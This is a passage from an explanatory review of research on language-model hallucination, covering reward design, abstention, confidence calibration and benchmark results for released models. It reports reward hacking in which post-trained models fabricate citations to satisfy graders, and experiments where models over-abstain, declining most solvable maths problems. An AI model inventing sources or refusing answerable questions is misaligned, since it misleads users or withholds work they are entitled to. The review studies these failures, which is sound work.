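The effect was strongest on hard questions. This is probably because the training method compares several answers to the same question and gives a correct answer more weight when most of the others are wrong. Each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its weight is (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about 2.6. If seven are correct, each gets (1 − 0.875)/0.33, or about 0.4. Any falsehood in the single correct answer therefore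 gets about seven times as much reinforcement as it would in a group with seven correct answers.

To study abstention, Atmakuru and Goyal replaced the correct answer with "None of the above", which made that the right choice. After training with the reward, models chose it less often, by 7.23 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from about 4 to 18 points. There was no consistent change for falsehoods from outside the training set.

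These tests make the falsehood easy to choose, because it is printed in front of the model and none of the other options is true. Atmakuru and Goyal say that choosing it doesn't mean the model would state it in an ordinary answer. They also found that the model became more likely to write the falsehood itself after the reward, which is closer to everyday use. The results show that this kind of training can teach a model its own mistakes, but they don't show how many of a chatbot's errors start this way. Yang and colleagues' models, which improved at recall, wrote no reasoning during training, so they had no such falsehoods to memorise.

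### Invented citations

References are a useful test of whether post-training encourages answers that only look reliable, because a made-up reference looks as convincing as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it. If people or programs reward answers for having sources, training could teach a model to invent sources. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score while doing worse at what the score is supposed to measure.

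Naboulsi (2026) tested the idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a pre-registered study whose predictions and methods of analysis were fixed publicly before any model answered a question. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third asked about well-known works, a third about real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation.

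Naboulsi tested four versions of each of three open models: the base model, the version after fine-tuning, the version after preference training and the final release. All twelve versions answered every question. An answer counted as a fabrication if any of its citations was fake, so answers without citations did not count as fabrications.

On the obscure questions, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final versions. These percentages apply only to those questions, although the study's abstract describes the rise as "across the board". The base models' low rate is also weak evidence of honesty, because they rarely cite anything. Only 5.3% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76.3% of the final version's.

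Most of the increase came with fine-tuning. Preference training added some more, and the last stage, which was reinforcement learning for two of the three models, made almost no further difference. This suggests that reinforcement learning is not the main cause of the increase for citations.

### What happens when a user asks for sources

The strongest evidence comes from changing only the prompt. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the fabrication rate of the post-trained models rose from 34.2% to 73.7%, while that of the base models fell from 9.0% to 0.8%. When the prompt asked for a long answer but didn't mention sources, the post-trained models' rate was about 45%, so length accounts for only part of the rise.

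Adding three more models later barely changed the result for post-trained models. But one of the three was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when it was asked for sources, so the request can increase fabrication in base models too.

Some of the increase comes from how the study counts fabrications. If half of a model's citations are fake, an answer with one citation has a 50% chance of containing a fake, while an answer with two has a 75% chance, even though each citation is equally likely to be fake. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the difference between base and post-trained models shrank considerably but didn't disappear.

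The citations were also hard to check. Automatic database searches agreed with one person's hand-checked labels only 46% of the time, so Naboulsi had a language model with web access review the doubtful cases. A later correction extended this review to citations that the searches had wrongly accepted as real. Without that correction, the post-trained models' rate still rose from 31.7% to 57.2% when the prompt asked for sources.

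### The failed prediction and the verdict

Fabrication rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works as on obscure questions, where a real source exists but the model probably doesn't remember it. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on the obscure questions. With the three extra models, the estimate pointed slightly in the opposite direction. This is evidence against the specific pattern that Naboulsi expected from reward hacking, but it doesn't rule out a simpler reward-hacking explanation, in which training rewards any answer with citations and so encourages fabrication on every kind of question.

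Another experiment supports that simpler version. Naboulsi trained a program to tell post-trained answers from base ones. The program used only surface features of the citations, such as how many there were, and not whether they were real. On a model family it hadn't seen, it picked the post-trained answer in 86% of pairs, mainly because that answer had more citations. A grader that doesn't check citations could therefore reward fabrication. The experiment doesn't show that the models' developers used such a grader.

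The models may also contain a signal that could help them avoid fabrication. A simple classifier using the internal activity of one 8-billion-parameter model separated the model's fake citations from its real ones fairly well, scoring 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Naboulsi warns that this doesn't mean the model knows a citation is fake. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on the citations.

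Naboulsi's answer to whether rewards cause the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven". Post-training also teaches models to do what users ask, so a model asked for two sources may invent them when it remembers none, even if training never rewarded fakes. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train the same model with different rewards and compare its citations. Shi and colleagues made that kind of comparison with unsolvable mathematics problems and found that changing what earned a reward changed how often models guessed.

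## Experiments that train models to admit ignorance

Shi and colleagues got models to abstain by adding unsolvable problems to their training. A broader remedy rewards abstention on any question the model would probably get wrong, even if the question has an answer. This can cut errors without losing many correct answers, but only if the model has some internal signal of which questions it can answer.

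### What a model can tell about its own knowledge

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested in two ways whether models can tell what they know. In the first test, a model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was correct. In the second, they trained the model to predict whether it knew the answer without first proposing one. Models did well at both, but their predictions in the second test carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where those predictions were poorly calibrated.

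Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) later looked for the sign inside a network in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and broke its internal activity down into features, patterns that often match something a person can name, such as a particular athlete.

One experiment tested a language model on an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, the model wrote "Pickleball". But when a user in a chat asked which sport he plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

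Lindsey and colleagues traced the second reply to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format activates these features, so the model declines to answer questions by default. An unfamiliar name activates them further. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, instead activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

This arrangement fails when the name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they partly suppressed the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues turned the "known answer" features down far enough, the model declined to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a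 large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls this kind of error a "misfire".

The researchers also turned up the "known answer" features for Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. This shows that the features affect the answer, but the account is incomplete. The changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and turning up the "unknown name" features didn't stop the model from answering the question about Jordan. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

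Features inside a model that are linked to "I don't know" can also respond to things besides a lack of knowledge. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found that such features became stronger when the model role-played as a child, on a question it could normally answer.

### Changing the signal changes the reply

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar features in three open models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Llama 3.1. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names, such as the film "12 Angry Men", and another almost only on unknown ones, such as "20 Angry Men".

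They then asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly all of them, while removing the feature from its weights made it decline far fewer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models.

Ferrando and colleagues had found these features in the base models, before any training to decline questions. Pretraining therefore seems to create them, and post-training seems to connect them to the reply "I don't know". This fits what Zucchet and colleagues found in small models, which were less confident about people who weren't in their training data but had never learned to act on that lower confidence.

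However, a model can recognise a name without having learned a particular fact about the person or thing named. Ferrando and colleagues also searched a small Gemma chat model for a feature that could predict its wrong answers on questions it didn't decline. The best one scored 0.73, where 0.5 is chance, so it would miss many errors.

The wording of a question can also change whether a model abstains. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but said it didn't know when the question began "Do you know the answer?" On another question, it abstained when asked directly but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. Further training made the replies consistent in both cases. The paper presents these as selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

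### A three-way reward

Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. Under binary grading, an answer has an expected reward of 0.3 and "I don't know" earns 0, so training favours the guess. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, instead give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. (Zhepei Wei, the first author, is not the Wei who led the work on SimpleQA.) The expected rewards are then

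an answer: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

"I don't know": 0

Answering now earns more than abstaining only if the answer has more than a 50% chance of being right, the same threshold as on a test that deducts one point per error.

As in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments, training reinforces replies that score above the average for their group. Wei and colleagues trained their comparison model with an ordinary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. If a group of replies to one question contains seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", all eight score −1 and training reinforces none of them. With the three-way reward, the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. If the group also contains correct answers, the abstention scores above average only when wrong answers outnumber correct ones.

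Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions that tests how well models use retrieved documents. They tested them on CRAG and three other sets of questions. The table gives average results, in per cent, when the models had to answer from memory. Abstentions are the remainder after correct and wrong answers.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
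| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | None added | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| | Ordinary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| | Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | None added | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| | Ordinary reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| | Three-way reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

The ordinary reward produced more correct answers, but it almost eliminated abstention and raised the error rate by 9 or 10 points. Compared with the ordinary reward, the three-way reward cut errors by about two-thirds in Llama and four-fifths in Qwen. The two versions of each model differed only in the reward, so this is direct evidence that a training choice can greatly change how often a model hallucinates.

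The models had also learned something about when to abstain. Compared with the ordinary reward, the three-way reward raised Llama's abstention rate by 48.5 percentage points but lowered its rate of correct answers by only 5.7 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, about 12% of the answers it withheld would have been right, compared with 60% of those it still gave.

About 40% of the answers that each model still gave were wrong. With a threshold of 50%, even a perfectly calibrated model can be wrong on nearly half of its attempts, so this error rate doesn't prove that the models were overconfident.

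### The same reward in models of different sizes

Wei and colleagues also used the three-way reward to train models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the percentages of correct and wrong answers on CRAG before and after training.

| Model | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 47.0 → 48.9 | 45.1 → 21.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | 45.1 → 38.1 | 45.4 → 16.2 |
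| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 49.0 → 50.4 | 38.4 → 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 48.8 → 56.6 | 43.5 → 19.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) | 56.2 → 58.2 | 27.1 → 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 58.5 → 57.9 | 26.4 → 17.3 |

Before the training, the smaller models made many more errors than the two largest. After the same training, each of the six was wrong on between 16% and 22% of the questions, so size then had little effect on how often a model gave a false answer. The larger models still generally got more questions right.

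The 70-billion-parameter model is widely used, so the method isn't limited to small laboratory models. Across the four sets of questions, its error rate fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%. In the same comparison, GPT-5 was wrong 28.3% of the time but right about 65% of the time. Wei and colleagues don't report a 70-billion-parameter version trained with the ordinary reward, so the effect of the reward itself is less certain at this size.

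### How many correct answers abstention costs

A model that abstains instead of guessing blindly, as in the birthday example, loses almost no correct answers. Real models often have partial knowledge, so their guesses are right more often and they lose more correct answers by abstaining. Compared with the ordinary reward, the three-way reward lowered Qwen's average accuracy from 28.6% to 18.6%, a loss of about a third of its correct answers.

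Developers can change how confident a model must be before it should answer by changing the reward for abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and abstaining earns r. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering is worthwhile when 2p − 1 is greater than r, or when p is above (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of r on Llama 3.1, which had retrieved documents to consult.

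| Reward for abstaining | Answer only above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced errors by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it again, to 0.5, reduced errors by another 3.6 points but correct answers by 6.1 points, so most of the answers given up in the second step would have been right.

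*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of trade-off across several models and datasets. A moderate reward for abstaining considerably reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

### Models that decline too much

Some methods make a model decline questions it could easily have answered. For one of their comparison methods, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers from the model to each training question. They replaced the training answer with "I don't know" if the model never got the question right, then fine-tuned the model on the result. Gekhman and colleagues had used a similar replacement successfully on short factual questions.

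The fine-tuning failed badly on a different subject, mathematics. Llama 3.1 originally solved 83.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. After the fine-tuning, it declined 91.3% of them and solved only 2.4%. With the three-way reward, it solved 84.6% and declined 2.7%, and its error rate fell from the original 16.3% to 12.7%.

The three-way reward can also fail if the grader is unreliable. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based program, the trained model abstained on almost every question. Its error rate was only 3.6%, but it gave essentially no correct answers.

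A strict grader could cause this by rejecting correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time but the grader accepts only 60% of its correct answers. The model then gets credit for 48% of its answers, so answering has an expected reward of 0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04, which is less than the reward for abstaining.

A model in this state may not recover by itself. If every reply in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal, so they don't push the model towards any other answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) examines this kind of collapse in training that penalises errors.

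Other researchers have tried to prevent excessive abstention by adjusting the reward to the difficulty of each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for models that search for information before they answer. It estimates the chance p that an ordinary version of the model answers a question correctly, then sets the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − p. Abstaining therefore earns 0.7 when p is 30%, compared with an expected 0.3 for answering, but 0.2 when p is 80%, compared with an expected 0.8. The method also reduces the reward for abstaining when the model declines too many questions in one batch. *TIAR* (2026) also adapts to the difficulty of the question.

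However, estimates made before training can go out of date. Wei and colleagues gave a full point for "I don't know" on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts. On average, the error rate stayed at about 19%, while accuracy fell by about two percentage points. They suggest that the model's knowledge changed during training while the list of questions stayed fixed.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

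A model trained with the three-way reward has a threshold of 50% built in, which won't suit every use. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid fixing a threshold. Their model always answers, but it also states its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is a penalty for misstated confidence. If the answer has a 30% chance of being right, the expected reward depends on what the model states:

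30% confidence: 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) − 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.09

90% confidence: 0.3 × (1 − 0.1²) − 0.7 × 0.9² = −0.27

Damani and colleagues prove that a model always gets the highest expected reward by stating the true probability, p, that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which is 0.09 when p is 30%. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

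Not every penalty for misstated confidence has this second property. A common alternative uses logarithms, and an honest answer at 30% would then have an expected reward of

0.3 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7 ≈ −0.31

A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn a better score, 0. In a small guessing game, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, but the same penalty didn't cause this behaviour on ordinary factual questions.

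In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen 2.5 on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. These questions require facts from more than one supplied paragraph, and they removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. The table compares the results with those from training with an ordinary binary reward. A calibration error of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy.

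| Version | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. It also improved the model's calibration on the six unfamiliar tests, while the ordinary reward made it worse. Prompting alone did little to improve calibration. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

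This method lets users see when an answer is uncertain, or lets developers withhold every answer below a chosen level of confidence. It doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers by itself, since about 38% of the model's HotpotQA answers were still wrong.

Rewarding a model for abstaining teaches it less about confidence than the confidence reward does. Damani and colleagues trained another version with 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error, then made it answer every question. It was as accurate as the model trained with the confidence reward, but its calibration error was 0.31. During training, it had only needed to learn whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%. The researchers add that a model that abstains on hard questions during training may stop attempting them, and so miss the chance to learn to solve them.

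### Unfamiliar subjects

Both methods work less well on questions unlike those used in training. The table gives the results of the Llama 3.1 model that Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG with the three-way reward, when it answered from memory.

| Test | Correct | Wrong | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 38.7% | 16.3% | 30% |
| HotpotQA | 33.2% | 18.9% | 36% |
| Natural Questions | 43.8% | 30.9% | 41% |
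| MuSiQue | 8.2% | 16.0% | 66% |

MuSiQue questions require several linked facts and are much harder than the others. The trained model abstained on about three-quarters of them, so its caution transferred. But two-thirds of the answers it gave were wrong, so it still overestimated its chances of being right. It would have scored higher by declining every question. It also answered only half as many questions correctly as the version trained with the ordinary reward, which got 16.4% right.

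Damani and colleagues' model had a similar problem on SimpleQA, where it got only 12.1% of the questions right. Its calibration error was 0.34, much lower than the ordinary version's 0.88 but still large. Its confidence also did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.60 on the scale where 0.5 is chance.

On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the same model got 91.3% of the questions right, but its stated confidence was off by 30 points on average. This time, most of the error must be underconfidence, because a model that is right 91% of the time can't overstate its accuracy by much. A developer who withheld its less confident answers could lose many correct ones. The ordinary version was off by only 9 points, but only because it stated high confidence on every test and this one happened to be easy.

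### Falsehoods that a model holds with confidence

Abstention can't prevent an error if the model gives no sign of doubt. On the unfamiliar tests, the ordinary version of Damani and colleagues' model was right only about 30% of the time when it stated a confidence between 80% and 90%. A developer who withheld every answer below 80% confidence would still have released those answers.

The confidence reward reduced the model's overconfidence but didn't remove it. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. On unfamiliar subjects, its confidence in competing answers could add up to more than 100%, although at most one could be right.

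Training can correct a confident falsehood when the training data includes the question, or one like it, with the right answer, because the model then loses reward for the error. Errors about isolated facts outside the training data don't get this correction. If a model has stored a false birthday as firmly as a true one, nothing inside it distinguishes the two, so requiring more confidence before it answers would remove true answers along with false ones.

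An outside source can help in such cases. When Wei and colleagues gave retrieved documents to the Llama 3.1 model trained with the three-way reward, its average accuracy rose from 31.0% to 44.4%, and its error rate fell slightly, from 20.5% to 18.8%. The model answered more questions with the documents, but nearly a third of its answers were still wrong.

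## What tests of released models show

Most of the controlled experiments used small models that researchers could retrain. Tests of released models can't isolate a cause in the same way, but they cover the systems people use. The dispute in the Times began with two such tests, whose results OpenAI published when it released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025.

### More right answers and more wrong ones

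One of the tests was SimpleQA. The other, PersonQA, asks about people, using publicly available facts.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA: hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA: correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA: hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1, but it also got more questions right. OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate. It described this effect as minor on SimpleQA and said the cause needed more research.

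More frequent answering may explain part of o3's higher hallucination rate on PersonQA. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, as the SimpleQA results suggest, o1 answered 63% of the questions and o3 answered 92%. About 25% of o1's answers were wrong, compared with 36% of o3's. At o1's error rate, o3 would have been wrong on about 23% of all questions. More frequent answering would then explain 7 of the 17 extra percentage points in o3's hallucination rate.

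The other 10 points could arise even if o3 did as well as o1 on the questions that o1 could answer. In that case, o3 would have got about 41% of its additional answers right. One would expect a lower success rate on questions that o1 had skipped.

Catastrophic forgetting explains o3's results less well. A model that had lost many facts about people should answer fewer questions correctly, but o3's accuracy was 12 percentage points higher than o1's. o3 may still have lost some facts while gaining others.

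Outsiders can't check much of this. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, said that PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test and that he knew of no further published details about it. He found the rise from 16% to 33% interesting but doubted that it deserved "dozens of headlines".

### GPT-5 reversed the increase

OpenAI released the GPT-5 models in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* presents gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, and gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. OpenAI tested all four on prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing enabled. It counted the false claims in each response rather than marking whole answers right or wrong.

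| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

About one in five of o3's responses contained a major error, compared with one in 21 of those from the newer gpt-5-thinking. The percentages imply that false claims fell from roughly 1.1 per response to about 0.3, while correct claims fell only from 7.7 to 7.2, so the improvement didn't come from saying much less.

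These results support Raila's statement that hallucinations aren't inherently more common in reasoning models. The reasoning model gpt-5-thinking had the lowest rate of the four, and o3 did about as well as GPT-4o. But the results don't show how GPT-5 would have done on PersonQA, where a model has to answer questions about people instead of choosing which claims to make. They also come from OpenAI's tests of its own models.

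### What web search changes

OpenAI also ran two public tests with and without browsing. In LongFact, models write long answers about concepts and about objects, such as people and places. In FActScore, they write short biographies. The table gives OpenAI's reported percentage of false claims, first without browsing and then with it.

| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
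|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 24.2 → 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 → 3.1 | 9.6 → 4.1 | 37.7 → 5.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 → 0.7 | 1.4 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9 → 0.6 | 1.8 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 → 0.9 | 3.1 → 1.9 | 7.8 → 2.1 |

Search helped most with biographies, which are full of dates and places that a model can't work out from a pattern. It reduced o4-mini's hallucination rate from 37.7% to 5.1%. Search made little difference on concepts, which many texts explain, and o4-mini's rate there rose slightly.

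Search also removed the smaller model's disadvantage. Without it, o4-mini made far more errors than o3 in biographies, but with it, o4-mini did slightly better on all three sets of prompts. This fits OpenAI's view that o4-mini's problem was a lack of knowledge, which a search engine can supply.

Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the false claims, though. On all three sets, gpt-5-thinking made fewer false claims without search than o3 did with search. GPT-4o, which is older than o3, also had much lower rates without search, at 0.9%, 1.1% and 5.6%. Its successor, gpt-5-main, did slightly worse than GPT-4o on two of the three sets but did better on real ChatGPT traffic.

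A model that rarely hallucinates on one task can hallucinate often on another. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* describes an outside test in which GPT-5, without internet access, got 39% of citations wrong. That was half as many as GPT-4o but about ten times gpt-5-thinking's rate of false claims in biographies. A model writing a biography can leave out a date it doesn't know, but a citation requires exact details.

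### A test that penalises errors

*AA-Omniscience* measures more directly what a model does when it lacks a fact. Jackson and colleagues used a language model to write its 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The tested models can't use tools, so they have to answer from memory.

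The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Since the test's "hallucination rate" is a failure-to-abstain rate, the net score follows from accuracy and this rate:

net score = accuracy − (100% − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate was 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. For GPT-5.5, the formula gives 57 − 43 × 0.86, or about 20, which matches its net score on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard that month. The table's figures for wrong answers and for Claude's accuracy are calculated with the same formula.

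| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 22% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 36% | 20% | 26 |

The figure of 86% is easy to misread, since GPT-5.5 was wrong on only 37% of all questions.

The choice of rate also affects how Claude and Gemini compare. Claude has a clearly lower failure-to-abstain rate, but if we set aside partly correct answers, about 30% of the answers each model attempted were wrong. A user deciding whether to trust an answer would have had little reason to prefer either model.

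### Two models that know about as much

Two successive Google models show how much abstention can vary when knowledge stays about the same. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy as 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's as 55%. The newer model's hallucination rate was 50%.

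Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy, but wrong answers fell from about 40% of all questions to about 22% with the newer model. It avoided many errors without losing correct answers overall. It may have made fewer lucky guesses but offset that loss with slightly better recall.

This loss is smaller than in the experiments with the three-way reward, where abstention sometimes removed many correct answers. The result also shows that abstention can improve greatly without a large improvement in knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2025) had already concluded when it introduced the test that high knowledge "does not guarantee low hallucination".

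### The newest models

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, showed a similar improvement. Artificial Analysis found that its hallucination rate was 51% at the highest reasoning setting, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement did not reduce accuracy.

OpenAI's own figures for the same two models were far lower, and the company changed them on the day of the launch. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found from archived copies of the announcement that OpenAI had changed Astra's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its "best estimate of available model performance". It continued to change the metric afterwards.

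Hallucination rates of 2% and 51% were published for Astra within a week. These don't necessarily conflict, because the rate in *AA-Omniscience* is always at least as high as the share of all questions answered wrongly, and the test uses difficult questions. Astra hallucinates less than Sol in both sets of figures, but the size of the difference varies.

Artificial Analysis changed the test in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis warns that scores from it aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

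On the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the highest accuracy, 68%, to Claude Fable 5.1. But Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, compared with 46 for Fable. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%. The formula gives roughly this breakdown:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 36% |

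Under binary grading, Fable would rank first. Carbon moves ahead once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half a point. Carbon's results also show that a model can answer more than half of a hard test correctly with an error rate of only 5%.

Claude Opus 5.5 came second with a net score of 48. Its accuracy at that setting was at most 66%, so its hallucination rate was at most a little over 50%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It wasn't among the three models with the highest net scores, so its net score was at most 46. Given its 4% hallucination rate, it must have got fewer than half of the questions right. It was wrong on at most about 4% of all questions, and it abstained or gave a partial answer on most of the rest.

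### Rates that rise and fall between generations

The original version of the test allows a comparison over about ten months. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models rose from 81% for GPT-5 to 86% for GPT-5.5 and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 51% for Astra. xAI's Grok 4 had a rate of 64%, and by April 2026 a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, at 17%.

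Anthropic's figures moved in the opposite direction. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, which implies a hallucination rate of about 73%, twice that of Claude Opus 4.7. But Fable was wrong on about 24% of all questions, only 4 percentage points more than Opus 4.7, and its accuracy was 21 points higher. Its hallucination rate is so much higher mainly because the rate counts only questions a model did not answer correctly, and Fable had far fewer of these.

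These changes are hard to reconcile with the idea that predicting text produces a fixed rate of hallucination. They also count against a steady trend in either direction, since a newer and more capable model may abstain more or less often than its predecessor.

The best net score rose from 4.8 when the test came out in November 2025 to 44 by September 2026. Claude 4.1 Opus held the top score at release, when only three models were above zero. Much of the improvement came from greater knowledge. Claude 4.1 Opus got roughly 36% of the questions right and 31% wrong. Fable's accuracy was 31 points higher, while its error rate was only about 7 points lower.

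### Vectara's test of summaries

These tests all use questions about the world, while Vectara's leaderboard measures whether summaries are faithful to a source document. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still lists the leaderboard with *AA-Omniscience* under factuality and truthfulness.

The New York Times reported in May 2025 that OpenAI and Google had reduced their models' hallucination rates on Vectara's test to 1% or 2%, while Anthropic's were around 4%. Reasoning models had higher rates, at 6.8% for o3 and 14.3% for DeepSeek-R1.

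The companies ranked differently on *AA-Omniscience* six months later. Artificial Analysis reported that Anthropic's models had the lowest hallucination rates and that OpenAI's position depended mainly on higher accuracy. The two tests covered different versions of the companies' models, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But a change in ranking is unsurprising, since the ability to abstain helps little when a model is given all the facts it needs.

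The hallucination rate of o3 varies widely by task, so no single figure describes it. The rate was 6.8% on Vectara's summaries, 33% on PersonQA and 51% on SimpleQA. On real ChatGPT traffic with browsing, 12.7% of its claims were false.

Vectara sells AI tools, so it may benefit if customers see hallucination as a lasting problem that they need help to manage. OpenAI has the opposite interest when it reports falling rates for its own models. These interests are reasons to prefer results that others can reproduce, though they don't make the companies' numbers wrong.

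### Why the cause remains unknown

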